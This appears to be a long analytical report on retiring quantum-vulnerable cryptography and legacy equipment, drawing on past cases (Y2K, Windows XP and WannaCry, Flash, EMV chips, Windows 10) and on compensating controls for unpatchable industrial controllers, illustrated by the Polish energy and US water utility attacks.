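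NIST published its roadmap, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030, meaning that users continue at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Dustin Moody, who leads the project, told gHale that no single strategy fits every use (*Roadmap to Quantum Transition*, 2026).

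NIST estimates that the whole change could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from the 2024 standards, it would finish between 2034 and 2044, so meeting the 2035 date requires nearly the fastest migration that NIST considers likely. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST's view that the federal deadlines "leave little margin". GAO's finding that no audited agency had finished its preparations also suggests that the schedule is tight. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set 2029 as the date for their own migrations, but that date does not commit them to refusing everyone else's old connections.

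On 1 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners of national security systems to speed up their cryptographic migrations. New purchases for those systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, writes that some readers took the NSA's statement to mean that all cryptography was broken, while others thought it meant everything was fine. The NSA asked owners to look for algorithms missing from its recommended list, but Garrett explains that a missing algorithm is not necessarily insecure. Chrome's warning symbols were easier to act on, because each one identified a particular certificate that the site owner had to replace.

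### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

AI has started to find weaknesses in the algorithms themselves. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for post-quantum signatures, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 28 July 2026) describes an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Halving 128-bit strength, for example, would reduce the guesses needed from 2^128 to 2^64, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours, for about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

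They could act that fast because nobody had deployed HAWK. By contrast, old systems were still using 1024-bit RSA keys in November 2026, although Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer had estimated in 2003 that a $10 million machine could break one in a year, and NIST had disallowed them for new signatures after 2013. That month, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two new weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk to recover many owners' secret keys together, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*.

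Bulk factoring matters most for old equipment. If breaking each key requires a separate, expensive calculation, attackers may decide a water utility's key isn't worth the money, but the utility loses that protection if they can spread the cost across thousands of keys. Owners of old equipment can't withdraw 1024-bit RSA in a day, and some may have it in read-only memory.

### Which deadlines held?

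| Algorithm or protocol | Early public warning | Official deadline | Practical break | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | May 2007, for US agencies | July 1998 | About 2010 in shops; Triple DES lasted longer |
| SHA-1 in web certificates | February 2005 | End of 2015 for new certificates; January 2017 for all | February 2017 | January to May 2017 in the main browsers |
| TLS 1.0 in card payments | 2004 | June 2016, postponed to June 2018 | 2011 | Exempt terminals could continue; browsers dropped it in 2020 |
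| 1024-bit RSA signatures | 2003 | End of 2013 | New weaknesses in November 2026 | Still in legacy use |
| RSA and related methods, against quantum computers | 1994 | 2030, 2031 and 2035 | None known | Migration under way |

The browser makers' SHA-1 deadline held best because a handful of companies controlled one end of almost every web connection and could update their software automatically. A site that ignored the deadline would lose its visitors. NIST could withdraw its approval of DES, but it could not disconnect banks that kept using it. The payment council could fail a merchant's security assessment, but the card companies behind it earn money when payments go through, which made a hard cut-off unattractive.

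Staged warnings helped because they reached owners who don't read standards and caused minor disruption before the deadline could cause major disruption. Mozilla's exceptions were too narrow to become a general extension. Each applied to one company, expired within months and required an embarrassing public request. Worldpay's exception still encouraged others to ask, as Ayer had predicted, but the final date for browsers did not change.

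Luck also played a part. Without the October 2015 cost estimate, Symantec's proposal might have passed, letting certificate authorities keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. One successful migration is weak evidence for a general rule, although the browser makers' quick retirement of early TLS supports the same rule.

### Where the comparison fails

Everyone moving away from SHA-1 already had a replacement, because NIST had published SHA-256 in 2002. But the owner of a discontinued pump controller has to choose another model, rewrite the pump program and test it on site. The new controller will be supported, but it will also contain undiscovered flaws.

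Cryptographic weakness has also been fairly predictable. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published estimates, based on calculations by Jesse Walker of Intel, that a SHA-1 collision would cost $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Better attacks made collisions somewhat cheaper than estimated, but the forecast was good enough for planning. Nobody can make such a forecast for an unknown flaw in a controller's web server. A new AI model can suddenly make the flaw easy to find, and the owner may learn of this only after an attack.

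Experts reviewed HAWK for two years without finding an attack that Mythos Preview found in 60 hours. This suggests that AI is also making it harder to predict how long algorithms will stay secure. That weakens the case for long timetables in cryptography and adds value to Vought's advice to build software whose algorithms are easy to change.

An enforcer also needs the device to depend on a connection that the enforcer can refuse. A payment terminal is useless without its processor, so First Data could make a shop replace a terminal by refusing its transactions. A pump controller can keep filling a water tower with no outside connection, and disconnecting it may be the safest thing its owner can do. That would make replacing the controller less urgent, the opposite of the effect on payment terminals.

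Finally, one date could cover every SHA-1 certificate because they all shared the same weakness. Controllers from different makers have different flaws, so no single date suits them all. The closest equivalent is each product's end-of-support date, which makers often announce years ahead, but the equipment works just as well after that date.

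## What do past retirements of software and hardware teach?

Equipment keeps working after its maker stops supporting it, so owners usually need another reason to replace it. In five well-documented cases, the reasons were a calendar date, the end of paid support, a switch-off built into the product, a change in who pays for fraud, and a rising annual fee.

### The year 2000

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory. From 1 January 2000, programs that did this would treat the current year as 00, so a pension system that subtracted a birth year of 35 would get an age of minus 35 instead of 65. The date was fixed and known years ahead.

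US federal agencies prepared their systems for the year 2000 using a method that GAO had published in 1997. Each agency listed its systems, ranked them by importance and decided whether to repair, replace or retire each one. Programmers corrected the code, and testers set the clock forward to see whether it still worked before the agency put the new version into use. The Office of Management and Budget wanted the most important systems ready by March 1999, nine months before the real deadline, and agencies had finished about 92% of them by then.

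The estimated federal cost of Year 2000 work rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, with $1.2 billion of the increase in the last three months, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). Agencies asked for emergency money that year, and GAO says they planned to spend much of it on repairs, testing and installation, and on new personal computers and network equipment.

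GAO's later review, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), credits much of the success to sustained oversight by both parties in Congress, regular progress reports, and cooperation with states, other countries and private companies. Agencies listing their connected devices in 2026 faced much less of this pressure.

Many Y2K repairs were temporary. Programmers often used "windowing" instead of rewriting every date with a four-digit year. A windowed program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was quick, and the programmers assumed that someone would replace the system within 20 years. Some of these systems were still running in January 2020, when a program with this window would read the year as 1920.

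People still disagree about whether the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses did much less than the US government and had few problems. They argue that owners could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. The repairs also missed some faults. In the last days of 1999, about 10,000 card terminals that the bank HSBC had supplied to British shops stopped working because they looked a few days ahead, into 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff didn't notice for months.

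The scarcity of serious failures on 1 January 2000 doesn't show whether the date repairs were needed, because nobody can test what would have happened without them. Repairs to large payment and benefits systems were probably necessary, but some checks of minor devices probably weren't. Waiting for failures is a worse plan for security flaws than for date errors, because an attacker can choose the most damaging moment and may do nothing the owner would notice.

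### Windows XP and the lapse of paid support

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and ended normal support on 8 April 2014. Licences were not the main obstacle to replacing it at the NHS, which had bought the right to use a successor, Windows 7, in 2010. About 85% of the NHS's 800,000 PCs still ran XP in September 2013, according to an estimate in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *UK government obtains XP support extension* (2014).

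The British government bought another year of Windows XP security updates for the whole public sector. Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support* puts the price at £5.548 million, which also covered Office 2003 and the email system Exchange 2003. In April 2015 the government's technology chiefs decided not to renew the agreement. The Government Technology blog's *Update on the Customer Support Agreement for Windows XP* (2015) explains that the deal was always a one-off and that departments had seven years' warning of the original end of support. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal* reports that procurement officials had already negotiated a replacement contract, which the technology chiefs rejected to force the remaining users off XP.

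London's Metropolitan Police had more than 35,000 computers on XP and negotiated its own contract with Microsoft. *Microsoft* (2015), a decision paper from the mayor's policing office (MOPAC), gives the price of a year's XP support as £1,080,000 in one place and £644,000 in another, apparently because someone swapped it with another product's price. Depending on which price is right, this one police force would pay 12% or 19% of what the whole public sector had paid the year before. The end of the national deal mainly meant a worse price for the force, which still had no plan to remove its last XP machines by March 2016.

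The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the government had told the trusts that run NHS hospitals to have "robust plans" to leave Windows XP by April 2015, but had no formal way to check whether they did. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts. None had passed, and the agency had no power to make them fix the problems.

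### Did XP cause the WannaCry outbreak?

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It spread by itself through a flaw in the way Windows shares files, and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it infected 34 hospital trusts and 595 GP practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The National Audit Office estimates that 19,494 appointments were cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

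Most of the machines infected in the WannaCry attack ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched 59 days earlier. None of the 80 affected NHS trusts had applied the patch as NHS Digital had advised in April. The official reviews do not support the many news stories that blamed Windows XP. On the day of the attack, about 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment still used XP, and more than 90% of devices used Windows 7. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), written by the chief information officer for health and social care in England, concludes that this was "not an attack on unsupported software".

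Outside the NHS, too, WannaCry mainly infected Windows 7 rather than XP. Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* reports that the security company Kaspersky found Windows 7 on 98% of infected machines. Kaspersky's research director, Costin Raiu, said in Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most* that the attackers' code worked only on Windows 7 and a server version from 2008. XP machines sometimes crashed, but the program did not infect them. In Computerworld's *No, Windows XP didn't fuel WannaCry*, Raiu counted fewer than a dozen XP infections, most of them apparently researchers testing on their own machines. The true number of XP infections may be higher, because Kaspersky can count only the infections it sees and Smart reports that a minority of the infected NHS devices ran XP.

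XP still made the disruption worse. Some MRI scanners and blood-test analysers ran XP, and hospitals could not update these machines themselves. They depended on the manufacturers, whose support was often poor, according to NHS England and NHS Digital. The attack infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, and hospitals disconnected others to protect them. Doctors could also lose access to images from a working scanner because staff had quarantined the XP computer that displayed them. Lee's 2026 statement that XP contributed to the NHS's problems is fair as a description of the disruption, though XP did little to spread the infection.

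The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimates that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, with £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT work, nearly all of it after the attack. The department calls these figures approximate. It had collected no systematic data on costs and assumed that the attack disrupted 1% of a week's care.

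Comparing the £92 million with the £5.5 million that the government saved by letting XP support lapse overstates what another XP contract would have prevented, because the contract would not have protected Windows 7 computers whose owners had not installed a free patch. Hospitals would also have had to install the XP updates, and their record on Windows 7 suggests that many would not have done so in time. If an attacker used AI to write an exploit within days of a patch's release, hospitals would have much less than 59 days to install the patch.

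On the day of the WannaCrypt attack, Microsoft released its patch to everyone still using Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003. Microsoft called this a "highly unusual step" in its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017). Until then, it had provided updates for these products only to customers with a custom support contract. A vendor may therefore already have a patch for an unsupported product but provide it only to paying customers.

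Giving such a patch away rewards owners who neither paid nor upgraded, and they may expect the same next time. Microsoft did release another free XP patch in 2019, for a flaw that it feared a similar program could use. But a self-spreading program uses each unpatched machine to attack others, so withholding the patch would also have harmed owners who had done nothing wrong. During an outbreak, protecting those owners seems to matter more.

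The NHS signed a new custom support agreement with Microsoft in June 2017, and a deal in April 2018 that included Windows 10 licences. By January 2018, 1.8% of NHS devices ran XP, down from 18% eighteen months earlier. The share was already about 5% on the day of the WannaCry attack, so most of the fall came before the attack and after paid support had lapsed. This is some evidence that the lapse pushed hospitals to drop XP, but they were also replacing old PCs routinely.

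### Adobe Flash and the built-in switch-off

Flash Player was a browser add-on for animations, games and interactive forms, and attackers frequently exploited its flaws. In July 2017 Adobe announced it would stop supporting the player at the end of 2020, and the main browser makers agreed to remove it on a similar schedule. Google said at the time that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a page with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Much of the migration had therefore happened before Adobe set a date.

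Besides ending patches for Flash Player, Adobe had built a date check into recent versions that blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. It also removed the player from its download pages, and argued that more than three years' notice had given everyone enough time (Adobe, 2021).

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) was not ready for the end of Flash. It had moved its busiest online forms to HTML5, an open web standard, and planned to move the rest during 2021. In *SARS addresses Adobe termination of Flash Player* (2021), the agency apologised to taxpayers and admitted that it had expected Flash to keep working after support ended. The mistake was understandable, because unsupported products usually keep working. Later that month, SARS released its own web browser that could still run Flash on the agency's site, which let taxpayers file their forms again but relied on a player that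 Adobe would never patch.

The switch-off also disrupted a railway in Dalian, China. Kaspersky's *A world without Adobe Flash* (2021) notes that accounts differ on how serious the incident was, but not on whether the end of Flash caused it. By one account, staff restored their system with an older copy of Flash that had no date check. If so, the switch-off left the railway running a less secure version than before.

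Adobe gave plenty of notice that it was retiring Flash, but a tax office or railway can read a notice without realising which of its systems will stop. A planned outage of a few hours in 2020, like those First Data used to find old payment terminals, would have shown both organisations what still depended on Flash.

The block also had exceptions. ICT Career's *Flash death looms* quotes Adobe's note that the final release was for "all regions outside of Mainland China". A Chinese distributor kept offering Flash there, and companies elsewhere could buy continued support from Harman, which worked with Adobe.

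### Payment-card chips and the liability shift

American shops kept swiping magnetic stripes long after most other countries had moved to chip cards. A stripe gives the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless for counterfeiting.

Card networks pushed American shops to accept chip cards, though no law required it, by announcing in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for certain fraud from 1 October 2015. A shop would bear the loss from a counterfeit if it could only swipe a customer's chip card, and a bank would bear it if the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had not issued a chip card. If both had upgraded, or neither had, the old rules still applied. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) reports that banks had absorbed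 about 60% of card fraud losses and retailers 40% before the change, and puts the cost of the whole transition at $6 billion or more.

This incentive is stronger for shops that sell more. Suppose counterfeit cards cause $9 of losses for every $10,000 of in-person card sales, and a new terminal costs $450. A shop with $500,000 a year in card sales could lose $450 a year by keeping its old terminal, so a new one pays for itself in a year. A café with $50,000 in card sales would need ten years to recover the cost. The café can reasonably wait, unless criminals start looking for shops that still swipe cards.

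Many shops missed the deadline for switching to chip cards. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015) cites one estimate that 25% of retailers were ready and another that 44% would be. A House Small Business Committee (2015) memorandum cites a July 2015 study in which fewer than 49% of small businesses knew about the change. Others had paid for upgrades but still could not comply. A New York supermarket chain spent about $700,000 on its systems before the deadline but was still waiting for certification the following March.

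Cash machines had later dates, in 2016 and 2017. Fuel stations got the longest extension. Replacing a card reader inside a fuel pump can mean replacing the pump. The networks first gave stations until October 2017, then extended the date to October 2020 and finally to April 2021.

Owners eventually replaced their card terminals. Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

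The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa (2019) reported that losses from counterfeit cards in March 2019 were 62% lower than in September 2015 across all US merchants, and 87% lower at those that had upgraded. Hayashi found that counterfeit fraud on debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but had risen to $9.10 by 2021. A 2026 update from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City puts it at $8.00 for 2023.

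Both sets of figures may be right. Visa's figures also cover credit cards and stop in early 2019, before the later increase. Visa wanted shops to upgrade, so it had reason to choose a flattering comparison. The chips worked, but American cards kept their magnetic stripes as a backup, which may partly explain the increase. A criminal can copy the stripe at a tampered fuel pump and put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the chip fails, the terminal may read the stripe instead.

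The change also affected who bore the losses. On these debit networks, merchants lost $7.90 per $10,000 of in-person sales in 2021, and banks lost $4.30. Cardholders' losses rose too, although neither the law nor the networks' rules on their liability had changed, and Hayashi could not determine why. Across all debit payments, including those online, merchants bore 49.9% of fraud losses in 2023, up from 38.3% in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. The liability shift succeeded in getting terminals replaced but was much less successful at reducing fraud.

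### Windows 10 and the rising fee

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Windows 11 requires a particular security chip and a fairly recent processor, so many computers that work well cannot run it. The following month Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not moved to it, and that another 500 million were too old. These are round numbers from a company that sells replacements, so they indicate only the rough scale.

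Owners who want to keep using Windows 10 can buy security updates for up to three more years. Microsoft's list price for businesses was $61 per computer for the first year, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. A business that joins late must also pay for the years it missed, so it saves nothing by waiting for a serious flaw to appear. Microsoft initially offered households a single extra year for $30, or free if they backed up their settings to its servers. It dropped the charge in the European Economic Area after pressure from the consumer group Euroconsumers.

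The fee works well on ordinary office computers. A utility with 40 of them would pay $2,440 for the first year, a reasonable price for time to plan. All three years would cost $17,080, more than half the price of 40 new computers at $800 each, and the utility would still have the old ones at the end. But if one of those computers runs a laboratory instrument that works only with Windows 10 and would cost $200,000 to replace, the owner will pay $427 to keep it for three years, and would do the same if the fee were raised to $2,000.

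Computers built into equipment may also lose support on a different date. Microsoft sells long-term editions of Windows 10 to manufacturers of medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment. The 2021 edition for such devices gets updates until January 2032, while updates for the 2016 edition ended in October 2026. Anyone relying on an inventory that lists only "Windows 10" could therefore misjudge the end of support by more than five years.

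Microsoft does not publish a running count of Windows 10 machines, so the number left in late 2026 is uncertain. StatCounter, which estimates market share from visits to websites, put Windows 10 at roughly four in ten Windows PCs when support ended. Its method largely misses computers that never browse the web, including many in hospitals and in factories, where TXOne's survey suggests old versions of Windows are especially common.

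### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Who set the date | Could it move? | Who paid | Exceptions | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | The calendar | No | Owners, including an estimated $8.7 billion for US federal systems | None, but windowing postponed some failures | Old programs with temporary date repairs |
| Windows XP in the UK | Microsoft | Yes, for a fee | Taxpayers, £5.5 million for the first extra year | Custom support contracts; free emergency patches | About 5% of NHS devices in May 2017 and 1.8% in January 2018 |
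| Adobe Flash | Adobe, with the browser makers | It did not | Website owners, who had to rebuild their pages | Mainland China; paid support for companies | Some forms and internal tools, on old or special players |
| Card chips in the US | Card networks | Yes, for fuel pumps | Shops and banks, at least $6 billion | Later dates for cash machines and fuel pumps | Magnetic stripes; about a tenth of in-person payments in 2022 |
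| Windows 10 | Microsoft | Yes, for up to three years | Owners, $61 to $244 a year for each business computer | Long-term editions; free updates for some households | Roughly four in ten Windows PCs when support ended; no firm count for late 2026 |

Owners acted most reliably when keeping the old system had consequences they could see. The year 2000 would break a payroll program regardless of its owner's view of the risk, and a shop with an old card terminal could see counterfeit losses on its statements. Windows XP computers, by contrast, worked the same after support ended in April 2014 as they had before. Owners of pump controllers face neither a date that will break the equipment nor a card network that will charge them for losses, so an insurer or regulator would have to impose a cost for keeping it.

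Computers inside larger machines were among the last to change. Card networks gave fuel pumps the longest extension for accepting chip cards, hospitals could not update Windows XP on their scanners, and a fee of a few hundred dollars matters little to the owner of an expensive instrument. A deadline that suits office PCs will therefore probably leave much of the unpatchable equipment in use. Regulators could set a later deadline for this equipment, as the card networks did for fuel pumps, provided that owners protect it in the meantime.

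The chip cards also show that replacing equipment is not enough if the old method still works. If a utility installs a modern controller but leaves the old one connected as a spare, attackers can still exploit the old one's flaws. The spare should stay off the network until it is needed.

These lessons come from an unusual set of five cases, all involving governments or very large companies, which is why auditors and economists wrote about them. When a small manufacturer closes and its customers run its controllers for another 15 years, nobody publishes a review, whether the result is good or bad. In most of these cases, owners could also buy a mass-produced successor, and the companies behind XP, Flash and Windows 10 still existed and could reach many users through automatic updates. An MRI scanner running XP is probably a better guide to what will happen with old industrial equipment than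 the other 95% of the NHS's computers.

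## How can a system be shielded without changing it?

Replacing old equipment can take years, and the owner has to protect it in the meantime. A compensating control is a protection that the owner puts around a system whose flaw nobody can remove. Most of these controls limit the messages that can reach the device, and a few limit the damage an attacker can do after getting through. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), written with agencies from six other countries, covers most of them. It advises owners to treat network controls around obsolete products as temporary and to set a timeline for replacement.

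### Known attacks and expected behaviour

Suppose a pump controller normally receives three kinds of message: a request for the tank level, a command to start the pump and a command to stop it. An attacker discovers that an overlong request crashes the controller. Defenders must learn of the flaw before they can write a firewall rule that looks for this attack. But a control that permits only the three normal messages blocks the overlong request even if nobody who set it up knew of the flaw.

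AI makes this difference more important, because attackers can more often find a flaw before defenders know about it. Industrial equipment also suits controls that permit only expected behaviour. Its traffic is far more regular than an office network's (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, *A False Sense of Security*, 2022), so an engineer can write down what is normal.

Such controls can still fail in two ways. An attacker who takes over the control-room computer can send a permitted command, such as "stop the pump", when doing so is dangerous. The firewall or gateway that enforces the rules also runs software, which may have flaws.

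### Removal from the public internet

The July 2026 attacks on US water utilities show the danger of a controller that anyone can contact. CISA observed malicious activity that month against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that most of the targets were controllers connected directly to mobile modems, many with no firewall in between.

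CISA (2026) says the changed passwords and network addresses led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites, according to the FBI and EPA. SecureWorld reports that CISA later said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which seems hard to reconcile with the boil-water notices.

Taking the controllers off the internet would have stopped these attacks, whatever flaws the controllers had. The owner can unplug the modem, or put a secure gateway in front of the controller if staff need remote access. Either measure protects only against outsiders who connect directly, so an intruder who already controls a computer inside the utility can still reach the controller.

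Censys, a company that scans the internet, tracked how quickly US water utilities closed off public access to their control screens. In October 2024 it found nearly 400 of these screens online, all running the same software. Anyone could view 264 of them and fully control another 40. Censys gave the list to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which worked with the software's maker to help the utilities. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that utilities had secured 24% of the open systems within nine days and 58% about a month later. By May 2025 fewer than 20 were still open.

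General warnings seem to work more slowly. Rockwell has told customers since at least 2018 not to connect controllers directly to the internet. Forescout found 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a fall of 47% in six years. The comparison is rough because 300 users of one product are easier to reach than thousands of scattered owners. The totals are also uncertain. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) gives about 1,512 to 4,148 for the United States alone, depending on the counting method. These figures also don't show how many attacks the removals prevented.

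### Segmentation and lists of permitted connections

To segment a network, an engineer first puts the controllers in their own section, often a virtual local area network (VLAN), which shares cables and switches with other traffic but keeps the controllers' traffic separate. The engineer then gives the firewall between the sections a list of permitted connections. For a pump controller, the list might have a single entry that lets the control-room computer connect to the controller's command port. The firewall drops everything else. The NCSC regards a simple list like this as the minimum between sections of an industrial network.

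Owners need to test the list, because a network can have separate sections and still let traffic pass between them. CISA and the US Coast Guard examined a critical infrastructure organisation at its invitation (CISA and USCG, 2025). The organisation had a separate section for industrial control systems but had configured its restrictions badly, so the team could connect to a machine there from a regular office workstation with a standard user's account. The team also found administrator passwords in readable scripts. The same passwords worked on many workstations, so an intruder on one could have moved to the others.

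There is little measured evidence of how much segmentation helps, since Faghani's simulation did not use real networks. Even a correct list lets the control-room computer send anything, including an exploit.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025 attackers damaged equipment at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, a Polish national incident response team, describes the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Each affected site had a FortiGate, a device that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote users. Its login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Some of these devices had also run for long periods with known flaws that let outsiders run code on them. The attackers erased the devices' settings and logs, so investigators could not recover complete records of the break-ins.

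Many of the sites had divided their networks into sections. But the FortiGate enforced the division, and the attackers had administrator rights on it, so they could give themselves access to every section. They then logged in to controllers with factory-set passwords. They installed corrupted firmware on one common model, which made those controllers restart endlessly. They reset other devices, changed the passwords and assigned unreachable network addresses, much as the attackers at US water utilities did seven months later. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies lost contact with them.

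A changed password protected some of the equipment. Some sites displayed their controls on Windows computers with a default administrator password, which the attackers knew and used to get in and destroy data. Computers with a different password survived because the attackers tried to guess it and failed. CERT Polska doesn't say how many computers were in each group, but the attack is evidence that changing a default password, which costs almost nothing, can protect a computer.

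Attackers also stopped a steam turbine that day at a plant supplying heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed this in August, after an investigation of more than three months. The attackers got in through a private APN, a mobile network that connects a company's devices without putting them on the public internet.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces how the attackers got from a wind farm's firewall to the controllers of a heating plant. They first reached the wind farm's mobile router, which gave them access to the grid company's private network. They scanned this network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password and was also connected to the plant's internal network. They used it to reach the controllers for the turbine and the water treatment system, then stopped those controllers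 and set passwords on them.

The attack worked partly because the private network let any device contact any other, a common configuration in Poland. In late July 2026, shortly before this report came out, the FBI and EPA had suggested private APNs as one way to protect mobile modems. That advice is still reasonable if the network operator prevents the devices from contacting each other. CERT Polska recommends this setting, and tells owners who can't check a private network to trust it no more than they trust the internet.

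The Polish firewalls also show that a shield in front of an unpatchable controller is another device the owner has to patch. This is usually a good trade, because firewall makers issue updates and staff can often install them without stopping the machinery, but it is a bad one if nobody installs them. The NCSC tells owners to update these devices routinely and replace them before support ends.

### Gateways that pass only permitted commands

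A list of permitted connections restricts who can contact a controller, and a gateway can also restrict what they send. The gateway compares each message from the control-room computer with a description of valid messages, which might allow requests to read the tank level and commands to set pump speeds from 0 to 50 hertz. If the message fits, the gateway writes a new one with the same meaning and sends that to the controller. The controller never receives the original, so an attacker can't use a malformed message to exploit a flaw in how the controller reads messages, even if nobody else knows about the flaw.

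Some firewalls do a simpler version of this, called deep packet inspection. They read each message and either drop it or pass it on unchanged. For example, they can allow commands that read a value and block those that change one. This protects the controller less than rewriting does, because any attacker's message that the firewall allows through arrives as the attacker wrote it.

Neither method can recognise every harmful command. Kus and colleagues point out that an attacker can time ordinary messages so that they push a process into an unsafe state. For example, a gateway that limited a pump to six starts an hour would prevent damage from rapid switching, but an attacker could still turn the pump off and leave it off.

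Engineers sometimes need to load a new program, which the gateway would normally block. If they open a permanent exception for this, an attacker can use it too, so it is safer to load programs on site with a cable. The gateway's code for reading incoming messages may also have flaws. For high-risk connections, the NCSC suggests products that check the structure of messages in hardware. Its advice on gateways is based on expert judgement and includes no figures for how many attacks they stop.

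### One-way links and the dispute over air gaps

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no way to send a signal back. A utility can put one between its control network and its office network, so that tank levels and alarms go out to a database that office staff can read. An intruder on the office network can't send anything to the controllers through that link, and so can't use it to exploit their flaws. Unlike a firewall, a diode can't be misconfigured to let traffic back in.

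A diode that points inwards offers much less protection, because it lets in malicious files as well as harmless ones. The NCSC also advises against using two diodes in opposite directions with software managing the exchange, since this restores two-way communication.

An air gap means having no connection at all. Lee, who works for Cisco's Talos group, argues that air gaps rarely last because staff and contractors take shortcuts. For example, someone sets up a wireless link for a quick repair and leaves it in place. People also find ways around data diodes when one-way traffic is inconvenient. Lee accepts that an air gap or a diode may be appropriate for some systems, but recommends relying mainly on segmentation and a modern firewall, which Cisco sells. In *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, claims its hardware products are "dramatically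 stronger than software".

Neither company supports its case with measurements, but the Polish attack is an example of the problem Lee describes. Grid companies there required a serial link for communication with each wind farm's controller, which makes it harder to attack the grid company from the farm. One farm's mobile router met this requirement, but it also had an ordinary network connection to the farm's firewall, and the attackers used that connection.

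However, a forgotten modem bypasses a firewall as easily as it bypasses a diode. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to keep searching for unknown connections, but a weak one to prefer firewalls. A diode is the stronger barrier if people outside only need to see readings. If they also have to send commands, they will be drawn to the shortcuts that Lee warns about, and a gateway that permits only those commands is a better choice.

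### Virtual patching

Virtual patching blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw before they reach the vulnerable system. *Deep ahead-of-threat virtual patching* (2020) describes the usual method, in which people write rules by hand for a firewall or similar device. Unlike a micropatch, a virtual patch leaves the vulnerable program unchanged, so it can protect equipment whose certification forbids any change.

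A rule based on a flaw stops more attacks than a rule based on one published exploit. Suppose a controller crashes when it receives a file name longer than 64 characters. A rule based on one exploit might block only the name used in that exploit, and an attacker could get past it by choosing another long name. A rule based on the flaw would block every name longer than 64 characters. *CyberRatings.org Announces Enterprise Firewall Test Results*, from 2024, found that firewall makers did not always cover variants of well-known exploits. AI models can probably produce such variants easily, which makes narrow rules less useful.

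In 2025 NSS Labs independently tested how well seven firewalls block known attacks, on behalf of the non-profit CyberRatings.org. The tests used 3,326 exploits and 5,752 evasion techniques. An evasion technique disguises an attack, for instance by splitting it across several packets. The firewalls' effectiveness ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%, according to *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce 2025 Enterprise Firewall Test Results* (2025).

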